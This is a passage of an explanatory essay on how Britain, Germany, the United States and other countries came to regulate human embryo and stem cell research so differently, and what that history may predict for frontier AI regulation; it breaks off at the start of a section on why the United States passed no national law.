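# What the divergent national regulation of stem cell research predicts for AI restrictions

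## What did governments have to decide about embryo research, and what did they choose?

Human embryo research is the laboratory study of human embryos in their first days of development. Scientists use it to improve fertility treatment, understand early pregnancy and, since 1998, obtain stem cells, which can turn into other kinds of cell. The research normally destroys the embryo, and people who believe human life deserves protection from conception consider that a grave wrong. No international code covers the subject (Matthews and Gallego Marquez, 2019, *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*), so each state has written its own rules, and these differ widely. Britain licenses research that is a crime in Germany, while the United States has withheld federal money from it without banning it.

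Governments now face a similar decision about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and their development. Supporters expect large benefits from the research, and some opponents think it should stop. If the causes that divided states over embryo research also apply to AI, the record of embryo regulation should help predict which states will restrict AI and how. No published study seems to have tested this, and a test has to start with what the embryo laws contain.

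### The science behind the laws

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins egg and sperm in a dish, and a doctor then places the embryo in the womb. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe achieved the first IVF birth in Britain in 1978. Clinics often end up with more embryos than a patient needs. They can freeze these surplus embryos until the patient decides what to do with them, and one option is to donate them to research. Nearly all British embryo research uses surplus embryos. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2025), in *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, counted 121 published British studies that used donated embryos and three that used embryos made for research.

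In its first week, a fertilised egg divides into a cluster of cells and then forms a hollow ball called the blastocyst. Some of the cells inside are pluripotent, meaning they can become any part of the body. In 1998 the American biologist James Thomson and colleagues worked out how to remove these cells and keep them dividing in the laboratory without losing that ability. Cells grown this way form a line of embryonic stem cells, and researchers have since explored using such lines against Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes, spinal cord injury and other conditions. Scientists derive a line around the fifth or sixth day, which normally destroys the embryo, but laboratories can then freeze the line, multiply it and send it abroad. A country that banned derivation would therefore still have to decide whether to allow research on imported lines.

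Scientists can make an embryo without fertilisation by replacing the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell, a technique called somatic cell nuclear transfer. Research cloning uses it to obtain stem cells, for instance cells that match a particular patient, while reproductive cloning uses it to produce a child. The laboratory step is the same in both, so a state that wants to allow one and forbid the other has to base its law on what happens to the embryo afterwards. Scientific American's *A Patchwork of Laws* describes countries that banned all cloning, countries that banned only reproductive cloning, and some that passed no law, often because legislators could not agree.

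Another source of cells appeared after most of these laws were passed. By inserting specific genes, researchers returned adult mouse cells to a state like that of embryonic stem cells in 2006, and did the same with human cells in 2007. Making these induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells) requires no embryo. But part of the argument moved to them, because scientists can turn pluripotent cells from either source into structures that resemble an early embryo. *Amendement no 521* (Genevard, Audibert and colleagues, 2021), proposed by deputies in the French National Assembly, would have required official authorisation for certain iPS cell research, not merely a declaration to the regulator. The Assembly rejected this stricter requirement, so the government's 2022 decree requires a declaration where such research raises specific ethical issues.

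### The decisions a state could take

Public argument tended to run several questions together. Legislators had to separate them, and the answers often came apart.

The most basic decision was whether researchers may destroy surplus embryos, which clinics would otherwise discard or keep frozen. Governments also had to decide whether researchers may create embryos for research, which many people who accept research on surplus embryos oppose. A British government committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock divided over both questions in 1984. Three of its sixteen members opposed all embryo research, and four others accepted it only on surplus embryos. Most of Europe has since taken the same position as those four. According to *Mending the Gaps* (2022), a review of stem cell policy in 46 European countries, states have largely committed themselves to a ban on creating embryos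 for research by ratifying the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on human rights and biomedicine. Britain, Sweden and Belgium allow the practice. Spain's law forbids it but defines an embryo by reference to a fertilised egg, so scientists may still create embryos by cloning.

Governments had to decide whether using stem cells from abroad would make them complicit in destroying embryos. A government that considers this destruction wrong may still let its scientists use existing cell lines, or it may decide that buying them encourages the destruction of more embryos. Public funding raised a similar question about whether taxpayers would be complicit. In its research programme for 2002 to 2006, the European Union paid for work with embryonic stem cells but not for the step that destroyed the embryo.

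Governments also had to decide who would grant permission for embryo research. *Modeling policy development* (Fabbri, Ginoza and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven research-intensive countries and found that most send embryo research to a central body for special review, while Sweden, China and the United States leave review to regional or institutional committees. Among the countries with central review, British and Australian authorities actively monitor the research they license, whereas Israel, Spain, Canada and Japan leave day-to-day supervision to the research teams and their institutions.

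### The kinds of rule that came out

Italy's Law 40 of 2004 forbids experiments on human embryos, except for procedures that serve the health of the embryo itself. According to The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws* (2012), the law as originally written also prevented a surplus of embryos by allowing clinics to create no more than three in a round of treatment and requiring them to implant them all.

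Germany compromised by allowing some imports of embryonic stem cells. The Embryo Protection Act of 1990 closes off every domestic source of embryos for research. The Stem Cell Act of 2002 bans importing embryonic stem cells in principle but exempts lines derived abroad from surplus embryos before 1 January 2002. A project must pursue an important research aim that other methods cannot achieve, and a scientist who imports cells without approval risks up to three years in prison. If the embryos had already been destroyed when parliament chose the cutoff date, German demand could not cause the destruction of new ones. In 2008 parliament moved the date to 1 May 2007, which kept the compromise but weakened this argument for it.

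The United States restricted federal funding. From August 2001 to March 2009, no federal money was available for work on stem cell lines derived after the policy's announcement, and only limited money was available for some older lines (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, 2015). A separate bar on federal funding for the destruction of embryos remained in force after that policy ended. Neither restriction made the research illegal in private laboratories.

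Britain's licensing regime is stricter in form than its reputation suggests, because embryo research is a crime unless the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has licensed the particular project. The project must serve at least one of eight purposes in the statute, such as treating infertility or increasing knowledge about serious disease, and it needs a clear end point and records that an inspector can audit. To make embryos for research, scientists must also show an exceptional need that surplus embryos cannot meet. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found 18 licensed projects in 2025.

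China comes closest to broad permission. Its Ethical Guiding Principles of 2003 let scientists derive stem cells from surplus embryos and from embryos made with donated eggs and sperm or by research cloning. The principles require informed consent and approval by an ethics committee, and prohibit trade in embryos. In 2012, The New Atlantis described them as vague and weakly enforced, and noted that the science ministry enforced them through its funding committees, which did not cover research funded by other sources.

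### Ten countries on one scale

The Hinxton Group, an international consortium on stem cells, ethics and law, sorted national policies into four types by how far they restrict deriving and using embryonic stem cells from IVF embryos and from research cloning. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, numbered these types permissive (1), permissive compromise (2), restrictive compromise (3) and prohibitive (4). The conference report *Avenues for Advancement* describes a very similar scale, which it attributes to a speaker named Walters. The most permissive states on that scale allow both research on surplus embryos and research cloning. The second group allows research on surplus embryos but no cloning, the third allows research only on existing cell lines, and the fourth allows no embryonic stem cell research.

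The placements in the table are Moon and Cho's, except those marked with an asterisk, which are inferred from the content of each country's rules.

| Country | Main rule and year | What researchers may do | Hinxton step | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, amended 2001 and 2008 | Use surplus embryos, make embryos and do research cloning, all under licence | Permissive | In force in December 2026 with a 14-day limit |
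| Sweden | Genetic Integrity Act 2006 | Use surplus embryos, make embryos and do research cloning, up to day 14 | Permissive | Same limit in 2023 (Fabbri and colleagues) |
| Israel | Ban on reproductive cloning 1999; guidelines 2001 | Do embryonic stem cell research after special review | Permissive | 14-day limit in 2023 (Fabbri and colleagues) |
| China | Ethical Guiding Principles 2003 | Use surplus embryos, make embryos and do research cloning | Permissive | 14-day limit and institutional review in 2023 (Fabbri and colleagues) |
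| South Korea | Bioethics and Safety Act 2008 | Use surplus embryos after five years' storage | Permissive | As described in 2019 (Matthews and Gallego Marquez) |
| Singapore | Bioethics Advisory Committee recommendations 2002 | Use surplus embryos; do research cloning case by case | Permissive* | As described in 2012 (The New Atlantis) |
| United States | Federal funding limits 2001–2009; no federal money for destroying embryos | Anything state law allows, with private or state money | Permissive compromise | No federal limit on growing embryos in 2023 (Fabbri and colleagues) |
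| France | Bioethics laws of 1994, 2004, 2013 and 2021 | Use surplus embryos with authorisation | Permissive compromise* | 2021 law in force; revision under discussion in October 2026 |
| Germany | Embryo Protection Act 1990; Stem Cell Act 2002, amended 2008 | Use imported lines from before May 2007 | Restrictive compromise* | Embryo research still a crime in 2023 (Fabbri and colleagues) |
| Italy | Law 40 of 2004 | Use imported lines, on which the law is silent | Restrictive compromise* | Still restrictive in 2022 (*Mending the Gaps*) |

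Only the British and French entries in the table are current to 2026. Those for South Korea and Singapore are old enough to be treated with caution, and Singapore's predates its general Human Biomedical Research Act of 2015. South Korea is also hard to place on the scale. Moon and Cho count it as permissive, yet Matthews and Gallego Marquez report that its 2008 law bans the creation of embryos for research. The most likely explanation is that the scale gives heavy weight to cloning, which Korean policy treated separately. Italy would count as prohibitive if its law covered imported cells, but *A Survey of Italian Physicians' Opinion about Stem Cells Research* (2014) reports that Italy has no specific rule on them. Germany, by contrast, regulates imported cells in detail.

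Countries on the same step of the scale can regulate research very differently. Britain and China share a step, although a British scientist needs a licence from a national regulator and faces prison for working without one, while China relies on guidelines and local committees. The scale records what a state permits but little about how closely anyone supervises the research. It also doesn't easily fit policies that work through funding, which makes the American position hard to compare with the others.

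Worldwide totals depend just as much on the cut-off points. *The limited application of stem cells in medicine* (2018), which drew on the Hinxton data, found that 77% of countries with specific legislation on embryonic stem cell research were restrictive or prohibitive. The restrictive category includes any country that prohibits research cloning, even if its scientists may derive new lines from surplus embryos, so 77% is not the share of these countries that had stopped the research. France would count as restrictive on that definition.

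Of the countries in the table, France has also changed its law the most. A 1994 law banned experiments on embryos. In 2004 parliament kept the ban but added exceptions for research likely to bring great therapeutic progress, and in 2013 it replaced the ban with permission under conditions. The head of the Agence de la biomédecine, which authorises the research, told Le Quotidien du Médecin, in *Recherche sur l'embryon* (2015), that the 2013 change had brought no rush of applications and that its significance was symbolic. The 2021 law reduced the requirement for work on existing stem cell lines to a prior declaration and set France's first time limit on growing embryos. The rules are due for another revision, and Willows (2026), in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, asks what it might mean for embryos, stem cells and stem-cell-based models of embryos.

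### The 14-day rule

The 14-day rule, which France adopted in 2021, is the nearest thing to a common international standard. It limits how long a laboratory may grow a human embryo. In Britain researchers must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, and anyone who continues past the limit faces up to ten years in prison. The streak is a groove that marks the start of gastrulation, when the embryo reorganises into three layers of cells from which the organs develop.

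An American government advisory board proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, but it never became American law. The Warnock committee recommended the same limit in 1984, and the British Parliament enacted it in 1990. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, made much of the scientific case. She argued that nerve cells have not begun to form before the primitive streak appears, so the embryo cannot feel pain. She also took the streak's appearance to be the last point at which an embryo can split into twins, and hence a plausible beginning of individuality. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists instead suggested 17 days, when early neural development begins, and the Medical Research Council preferred the end of implantation.

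Warnock later conceded that a slightly different number of days would have worked. She wanted a fixed number because "everyone can count up to 14", as BioEdge quotes her in *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), and everyone can keep records. A regulator can check a date without first deciding when a person begins to exist, a question the committee had deliberately left open.

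The 14-day rule does not prevent stem cell research, because scientists derive embryonic stem cells about a week before the limit. It also doesn't settle whether anyone may make embryos for research. Whether it covers embryo models grown from stem cells depends on how each country defines an embryo. Australian regulators decided that their definition included one such model, while Britain has no specific law on them. For a quarter of a century the limit had no practical effect even on the research it was meant to restrict, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos to 12 or 13 days, and serious calls to change the limit began at about that time.

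By then the rule had spread. Among 21 countries with large research budgets, Matthews and Gallego Marquez counted nine with a limit at 14 days or at the primitive streak and five more with only a 14-day guideline. Five banned embryo research, Switzerland stopped it at seven days, and Brazil had set no limit. There is now pressure to extend the 14-day limit. The HFEA recommended 28 days in 2024, as PET, a British charity, reported in *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded its own review by proposing a maximum of 30 days, with the HFEA approving a specific time limit for each project that goes beyond day 14.

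### The parallel choices for frontier AI

A government regulating frontier AI has similar options. It can ban a kind of development outright, as several proposals would do for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. It can require a licence before a company trains or releases a model. It can impose duties such as safety testing on every model above a training compute threshold, a set amount of computation. An inspector can check that amount against records, as with the number of days an embryo has been grown. It can ask only for disclosure, much as France asks for a declaration from scientists who work with existing cell lines. Or it can make no special rule and leave AI to the general law.

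## Why did Britain license what Germany made a crime?

In 1982 neither Britain nor West Germany had a law on embryo research. Both governments asked experts for advice, and the two groups' recommendations differed less than the laws that followed. Most of the British committee wanted to license research on embryos up to 14 days old. The German group wanted to punish anyone who made embryos for research, but would have allowed some experiments on surplus embryos. Four members of the British committee held a similar view, accepting research on surplus embryos only. By the end of 1990 Britain had enacted its committee's proposal and Germany had banned the research altogether, so much of the explanation must lie in the years between the reports and the laws.

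### The Warnock and Benda reports

Margaret Thatcher's government set up the Warnock committee in the summer of 1982. *Controlling Controversial Science* (McManigal, 2013) reconstructs its history from archives and interviews with many of the people involved. Ministers privately favoured the research, but they didn't want to appear to let scientists work unchecked or to give in to a hostile public. A committee helped with both problems. Mary Warnock had already led an inquiry into animal experiments, and she was convinced from the start that embryo research needed regulation. She told McManigal that without it there would be a free-for-all, followed by a criminal ban.

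Her report appeared in July 1984. It distinguished the morality of embryo research, on which people would go on disagreeing, from the law, which has to apply to everyone. The committee therefore left open when a person begins to exist and asked how much protection an embryo should have at each stage of development. Jack Scarisbrick, a former chairman of the anti-abortion group LIFE, thought this "simply ducked the crucial question". Many scientists also disliked the report, because it proposed a statutory authority to license and inspect their work.

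Germany's first IVF baby was born in 1982. The federal ministries of justice and research then set up a working group under Ernst Benda, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court. The group reported in November 1985. According to *Stem Cell Politics in Germany and the United States* (Banchoff, 2008), the parties in parliament soon took a stricter position than the group had.

One reason may be the choice of ministry. Rothmayr (2006), in *Explaining Restrictive ART Policies in Switzerland and Germany*, points out that the Ministry of Justice led the drafting of the German law. This gave legal experts a strong position and made the constitution the main subject of debate. In Britain the health department was in charge, and much of the debate was about infertility and inherited disease.

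### From the reports to the laws

Britain came close to banning embryo research before it had any law on the subject. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which would have stopped such research. Its sponsor was Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP and former Conservative minister who did not belong to the anti-abortion movement and said he acted out of a general feeling of repugnance. The vote, on second reading, approved the bill only in principle. As a private member's bill, it needed the government to give it more debating time, but ministers declined and it failed that June.

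McManigal concludes that MPs would probably have banned the research if the government had found the time. That may be slightly too strong, since fewer than half of all MPs voted and the House of Lords would also have had to agree. Still, a large majority of the MPs who voted supported prohibition, even though Britain later became known for its permissive law.

The government then delayed legislating. The Medical Research Council, which funds much of British medical science, had announced a voluntary licensing body early in 1985, so research continued under rules similar to Warnock's. Ministers published a consultation paper in December 1986 and their plans for a law in November 1987. They promised a free vote on embryo research, in which the parties would not tell their members how to vote. Some critics suspected that the government was waiting for opposition to fade, while ministers blamed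 a crowded timetable.

Whatever the motive, the delay helped supporters of embryo research. When Parliament debated the plans in early 1988, 11 of the 22 speakers in the Lords supported the research and six opposed it. In the Commons, 11 of 20 supported it and seven were opposed. Scientists and patient groups had been campaigning since the Powell vote and could now point to a new technique. Doctors hoped to test IVF embryos for inherited disease before placing them in the womb, which could spare some couples a late abortion. This prospect persuaded even some MPs who opposed abortion.

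The government introduced its bill in the Lords, where eminent scientists and the Archbishop of York spoke in favour of embryo research. In February 1990 the Lords rejected a ban by 234 to 80. In April the Commons supported research by 364 to 193, with Thatcher and all but four of her cabinet voting in favour. Ministers had also agreed to let MPs use the bill to change the time limit for abortion, and they scheduled that vote for the next day. McManigal argues that this drew the anti-abortion campaign away from embryos at the decisive moment. Just before the votes, campaigners sent MPs plastic models of an 18-week-old foetus. The whole bill passed its third reading by 303 to 65, this time with the government instructing its MPs to support it.

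The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the HFEA, which replaced the voluntary body in 1991. The chair, the deputy chair and more than half of the members had to come from outside science and have no personal interest in IVF or research. In the late 1990s the HFEA had about 30 staff and an annual budget of under £2 million, most of it from licence fees. The Act allowed the HFEA to license research for five purposes, all connected with reproduction or congenital disease. It also let ministers add purposes by regulation, which became very important ten years later.

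Germany's Ministry of Justice published a first draft of its embryo law in 1986. A joint working group of the federal government and the states asked for more restrictions, and the bill that went to parliament in 1989 was stricter. The Embryo Protection Act, passed in December 1990, makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to fertilise an egg for any purpose except pregnancy or to use an embryo in any way that does not serve its own survival. The Act omitted Benda's exception for surplus embryos. The main research organisations had asked for a 14-day limit much like the British one, but they had no influential allies.

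The governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats passed the Act against the votes of the Social Democrats and the Greens. According to Rothmayr, the opposition parties voted no because they wanted a stricter law.

Rothmayr also gives a constitutional reason why Germany used the criminal law. Until 1994 the constitution gave the federal parliament power over criminal law but not over reproductive medicine as such. Amending it required a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which the parties could not reach while they still disagreed about what the rules should be. Parliament therefore wrote a criminal statute. It would have been hard to set up a German HFEA in 1990 even if a majority had wanted one. But this does not explain why the ban was total, because a criminal statute could have exempted research on surplus embryos, as the Benda group had suggested.

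### Why the German parties agreed

The first article of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, makes human dignity inviolable, in response to the crimes of the Nazi state. In 1975 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law liberalising abortion, and held that the constitution's protection of dignity and life covers the embryo after implantation in the womb. The court did not say whether this also applied to an embryo in a dish, and Banchoff notes that it still had not by 2008. Most legal experts in the 1980s thought the constitution protected these embryos too, from fertilisation onwards, and the Act of 1990 followed their view.

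The Christian Democrats had opposed the abortion reform that the court struck down, so a law to protect embryos fitted their existing policy. The Social Democrats and Greens supported abortion rights but also wanted to protect embryos, for different reasons. Opposition to fascism was central to the German left's identity, and German doctors had taken part in the Nazis' forced sterilisation and killing of disabled people. Many on the left saw embryo selection and experiments as a new start for eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who is born. Feminist groups made a related case against reproductive medicine and genetic engineering, and held a national convention on the subject in 1985.

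Party competition also worked against embryo research. The Greens, who wanted to ban IVF itself, had entered parliament in 1983 and won 8.3% of the vote in 1987, mostly by taking votes from the Social Democrats. Rothmayr suggests that this made it harder for the minority of Social Democrats who favoured research to be heard. The Catholic and Protestant churches issued a joint declaration against embryo research in 1989. Only one party in parliament, the small Free Democratic Party, supported some research.

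It is hard to establish how much of this came from the memory of Nazi crimes. Alexandra Schwarzkopf, in Mazzolini and Rheinberger's *Differing Routes to Stem Cell Research* (2012), found few explicit references to the Nazi period in two later parliamentary debates on stem cells. Three of 13 speakers mentioned it in April 2002, and two of 21 in April 2008. She thinks the memory was so widely shared that most speakers didn't need to mention it. That is plausible, but it makes the memory's influence hard to test, because both silence and frequent mention would count as evidence for it.

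The dignity clause did not settle what the law had to be, either. Peter Hintze, a Christian Democrat who wanted looser rules, argued in 2002 that a state could violate dignity by omission if it denied help to critically ill people. In the same volume, the lawyer Jochen Taupitz notes that under the law on imported stem cells that parliament passed that year, the authorities may not refuse an import merely because someone destroyed an embryo to obtain the cells. He infers that parliament did not regard this past destruction as a violation of dignity in itself.

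Switzerland never had a Nazi government, yet its 1998 law on assisted reproduction was almost as strict as Germany's. Rothmayr found a similar political alliance there, between religious conservatives and a left that distrusted technology, and found that a justice ministry was again in charge. The Nazi past probably made the German alliance broader and more durable, but the Swiss case suggests that such an alliance can produce strict laws without that history.

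### When stem cells arrived

By 1998 both countries had laws written without stem cells in mind. The British Act allowed embryo research on infertility and congenital disease, but not research aimed at treating diseases such as Parkinson's. In December 1998 an official working group recommended that ministers add the treatment of such diseases to the permitted purposes. The public had just turned against genetically modified food, and ministers were nervous. In June 1999 they asked for a second report, which Liam Donaldson, the government's chief medical officer, published in August 2000 with much the same recommendation.

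The government then used its power to add purposes by regulation. This avoided the need for a new bill, and MPs could accept or reject a regulation but not amend it. Yvette Cooper, the health minister who presented it, told MPs that "Parliament is not being asked to cross the Rubicon today", because it had already accepted embryo research in 1990. She argued that anyone who supported research into congenital disease should also support research into other serious diseases. If the research led to cures, she said, "nursing homes throughout the country could be emptied".

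The Commons approved the regulation by 366 to 174 in December 2000. The outcome in the Lords was less certain, because some members who supported the research thought such an important change needed a full bill. Religious leaders asked for a delay while a committee studied the question. The government instead offered a committee that would start work after the regulation passed, and the Lords rejected the delay by 212 to 92 in January 2001. The committee endorsed the new rules in February 2002, and the HFEA issued its first stem cell licences immediately after.

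Opponents had reason to complain about this procedure, because the regulation also opened the way to research cloning, which Parliament had not discussed in 1990. The Act defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, and in late 2001 a court ruled that cloned embryos therefore fell outside it. The government hurried through a separate ban on reproductive cloning and won the original case on appeal in 2003, which brought cloned embryos under the Act although its wording barely covered them.

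Germany's 1990 Act clearly forbade scientists to derive stem cells from embryos, but it did not mention cells from abroad. In 2000 Oliver Brüstle, a neuropathologist in Bonn, applied to the German Research Foundation for money to work with imported cells. The foundation postponed its decision so that parliament could settle the matter. Parliament's commission of inquiry opposed imports. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, a Social Democrat who favoured the research, had appointed a separate National Ethics Council, and most of its members recommended allowing imports.

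On 30 January 2002 members of parliament chose between three motions that cut across party lines. None would have let German scientists derive stem cells themselves. One would have banned imports completely, one would have permitted them fairly freely, and the third was the import compromise. The complete ban had the most support at first, but the compromise won the second round by 340 to 265 and became the basis of the Stem Cell Act later that year.

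The cutoff date soon caused trouble because the older cell lines deteriorated and some were contaminated with animal products and viruses. Parliament moved the date in April 2008, with 346 members voting for the change. Only 118 supported a motion to end stem cell research in Germany. Annette Schavan, the Christian Democratic research minister, defended the change as a single adjustment that would allow limited research to continue, and assured parliament that the Embryo Protection Act was "not up for debate". Her opponents still accused her of opening the way to further loosening of the rules.

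### Did the first law decide the later ones?

The British and the Germans argued from similar values, above all the protection of human life and solidarity with the sick, but adopted very different rules. In *Path Dependence and Value-Driven Issues*, the political scientist Thomas Banchoff (2005) attributes the difference to the laws and institutions that each country already had when stem cell research emerged. His argument relies on path dependence, the tendency of earlier laws and institutions to narrow what later governments do. Scholars had applied the idea mainly to economic policy and the welfare state, where the mechanism is fairly easy to see because people who receive a pension will defend it. Banchoff extended it to conflicts over values.

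The debates of 2000 to 2002 show how existing law could shape later policy. It can determine which side has to seek a change. British supporters needed one vote on a regulation that nobody could amend. German supporters of deriving stem cells would have had to repeal part of a criminal statute, and they did not try. Existing law can also change which positions count as consistent. Cooper could tell MPs that they had accepted the principle in 1990, while Germany's Catholic bishops could say that imports went against the spirit of Germany's own 1990 Act.

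Britain's law also created an organisation, the HFEA. By 2000 it had nearly a decade of experience, and Cooper could promise nervous MPs that it would examine every project. The HFEA was not neutral about whether embryo research should happen. Suzi Leather, who chaired it from 2002 to 2006, confirmed to McManigal that it did not appoint people who opposed the activities it regulated. Germany's ban created no comparable body with experience of supervising embryo research.

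McManigal tested the British case against political scientist Paul Pierson's criteria for path dependence: more than one outcome must be possible at the start, small or accidental events must affect the choice, the order of events must matter, and the choice must become harder to reverse later. Britain meets all four fairly well. A ban was possible in 1985, and the timetable helped to prevent it. The Act came before research on human embryonic stem cells, so ministers could extend it instead of starting again. McManigal does not claim that the Act alone explains the result, but thinks a new law in 2001 would have taken much longer and might have been more restrictive.

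Some evidence counts against the argument that first laws are very hard to escape. France replaced its ban on embryo experiments with conditional permission. A defender of path dependence could reply that France moved in small steps and formally kept a ban for most of the process. That is true, but a theory that can explain both lasting laws and gradual reversals does not predict very much. Switzerland also loosened its rules in 2004, when voters approved a law that let scientists derive stem cells from surplus embryos, with 66.4% in favour. This is weaker evidence than the French reversal because the earlier Swiss law had dealt only partly with embryo research.

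A bigger problem is that the German laws of 1990 and 2002 may have a common cause. If German politicians distrusted embryo research throughout this period, they might have passed a strict law in 2002 even without the earlier one. The first law would then reflect the national culture and have had little effect of its own. The voting in January 2002 gives this explanation some support, since a complete import ban initially had more backing than either alternative. Many Greens, Christian Democrats and church leaders were still making the arguments they had made in the 1980s.

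National culture explains Britain's choice much less well. The Commons voted heavily for a ban in 1985 and heavily for research in 1990, and a nation's culture does not reverse in five years. A poll from around the time of the Warnock report found that 85% of Britons opposed experiments on human embryos, although press reports suggested that most people knew little about the subject. Public opinion in Britain and Germany also seems to have been fairly similar when stem cell research emerged. Banchoff cites a survey from the winter of 2000–01 in which considerable majorities in Britain, Germany, France and the United States worried that science might transform nature too much. Equally solid majorities in all four countries accepted the cloning of human cells to make organs for transplants.

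The two countries did differ in the law they had before either legislated on embryos. German politicians had a dignity clause from 1949, an abortion ruling from 1975, and a constitutional court that might strike down a permissive statute. British MPs faced no such court. Culture and earlier law are hard to separate in Germany because the country had written its response to the Nazi past into its constitution. Banchoff's argument holds despite this objection, but the German path has to start well before 1990. Anyone using the argument to make predictions would need to examine both the older law that applies to a new technology and the first statute written for it.

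The earlier laws also explain details that culture cannot. Germany spent two years arguing about imports because its Act did not mention them, while Britain argued about a list of purposes because its Act contained one. The first laws seem to have determined what the later debates were about. In Britain, the Act of 1990 probably also affected who won. In Germany, the same side might have won anyway. Two countries are too few to settle whether early laws affect who wins, and comparisons of many countries offer a better test.

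### The two laws in 2026

Britain is now considering how far to extend its law, using the institutions that came out of the Warnock report. In *Modernising fertility law* (2023), the HFEA asked for broader powers and an Act that could better accommodate new science, but said explicitly that it did not want to break with Warnock's settlement. In 2024 it went further and recommended extending the 14-day limit to 28 days. Parliament created the HFEA to enforce that limit, and the regulator has become one of the main advocates for relaxing it, as path dependence would predict.

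The Nuffield Council on Bioethics made its 30-day proposal after what it described as the most extensive review since the rule became law. The extra time would let researchers study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes and how organs first form. The Council expects this research to help improve IVF and reduce miscarriages. The review included a public dialogue, and Wellcome, a foundation that funds medical research, paid for the project with a grant.

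Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, criticized the proposal in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She argued that the public supports a longer limit because it expects medical benefits, and that it learns about those benefits from scientists who would gain from the change. She added that scientists had once promised cures from embryonic stem cells, and that those promises now look exaggerated. Cooper's remark about empty nursing homes is a fair example. Her objection is a good reason to discount the more confident forecasts, though it does not show that research beyond 14 days would be useless.

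The government cannot make this change the way it made the one in 2001, because the 14-day limit is in the Act itself. The HFEA acknowledges that Parliament would have to change the law to set a new limit. MPs could then propose amendments on any part of the subject, including abortion, as they did in 1990. This makes the proposal a harder test of the Warnock settlement than the stem cell vote.

Germans are still debating whether to allow embryo research at all. In 2021 the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, called for a law permitting research on surplus embryos, roughly what the Benda group had recommended in 1985, but the research was still a crime in 2023.

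## Why did the United States withhold money instead of forbidding the research?

The United States had expert advice on embryo research three years before Britain appointed the Warnock committee. In 1977 Pierre Soupart, a scientist at Vanderbilt University, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to fund a study of genetic abnormalities in IVF embryos. Federal rules required an Ethics Advisory Board to review any such project first. In 1979 the board proposed its 14-day limit and concluded that it was acceptable for the government to fund research within that limit.

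No health secretary acted on this advice. The board's money ran out in 1980 and later administrations didn't appoint a new board, but the rule requiring its review stayed in force. As a result, NIH could not fund research on IVF embryos for more than a decade, although Congress had never voted to stop it. Soupart died without receiving his grant. Meanwhile, American IVF developed in private clinics, paid for by patients and largely outside federal supervision.

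Congress removed the requirement for review in 1993, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency. NIH then convened a panel of 19 experts, who recommended in September 1994 that it fund research on surplus embryos and, in limited cases, the creation of embryos for research. Republicans won both chambers of Congress that November. In December President Clinton ruled out federal money for creating embryos, but NIH could still fund work on surplus ones. Congress banned that funding too before NIH had awarded any such grants.

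### The Dickey–Wicker amendment

Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, two Republican members of the House of Representatives, added a funding ban to the annual bill that funds the health department. The Dickey–Wicker amendment, which took effect in January 1996, denies federal money for creating embryos for research, and for research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury or death" greater than federal rules allow for a fetus in the womb. *Congressional Activity on hESC Research*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, traces the amendment through every such spending bill from 1996 to 2009, and the amendment is still in force.

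Congress wrote the amendment before anyone had isolated human embryonic stem cells. The version summarised for Congress in *Human Embryo Research* (Stith-Coleman, 1998) covered the creation and destruction of embryos but did not mention cells taken from them. James Thomson derived the first lines in 1998 with private money, in a laboratory he kept separate from his federally funded work. In January 1999 the health department's chief lawyer advised that a stem cell is not an embryo. NIH could therefore pay for research on a line if someone else had paid to derive it.

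President George W. Bush took office before NIH had awarded any grants on this basis. On 9 August 2001 he accepted the lawyer's distinction but added a cutoff date, so federal money could support work only on lines that already existed. He wanted to avoid encouraging anyone to destroy more embryos, as did the German parliament when it chose its import compromise less than six months later. Bush said more than 60 lines qualified, but only about 21 ever became available to researchers.

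Congress tried twice to remove the cutoff date. In July 2006 the Senate voted 63 to 37, with 19 Republicans in favour, to pass a House bill funding research on newer lines from surplus embryos. Bush vetoed it, his first veto as president, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. He vetoed a similar bill in June 2007 and on the same day ordered NIH to support ways of making pluripotent cells without destroying embryos. Scientists reported the first human iPS cells that November, and Bush's supporters took this as vindication.

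President Obama lifted the restriction on 9 March 2009. Under the guidelines that followed, NIH could fund work on any line derived from surplus embryos if the donors had given proper consent. But that same week Obama signed a spending bill that renewed Dickey–Wicker, so deriving each new line still required private or state money.

Two researchers who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, argued in court that deriving a line and using it were parts of the same research, so Dickey–Wicker forbade federal funding for both. In August 2010 a federal judge agreed and suspended the funding. Scientific American's *A 1996 Federal Budget Amendment Darkens the Future of Embryonic Stem Cell* pointed out that scientists now faced stricter rules than under Bush, because the suspension covered the older lines too. An appeals court lifted the suspension temporarily on 9 September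 and overturned it in April 2011. The judges found the amendment ambiguous and NIH's interpretation reasonable, and noted that Congress had kept renewing the wording while knowing how NIH read it. The case ended in January 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

### Why neither side got a national law

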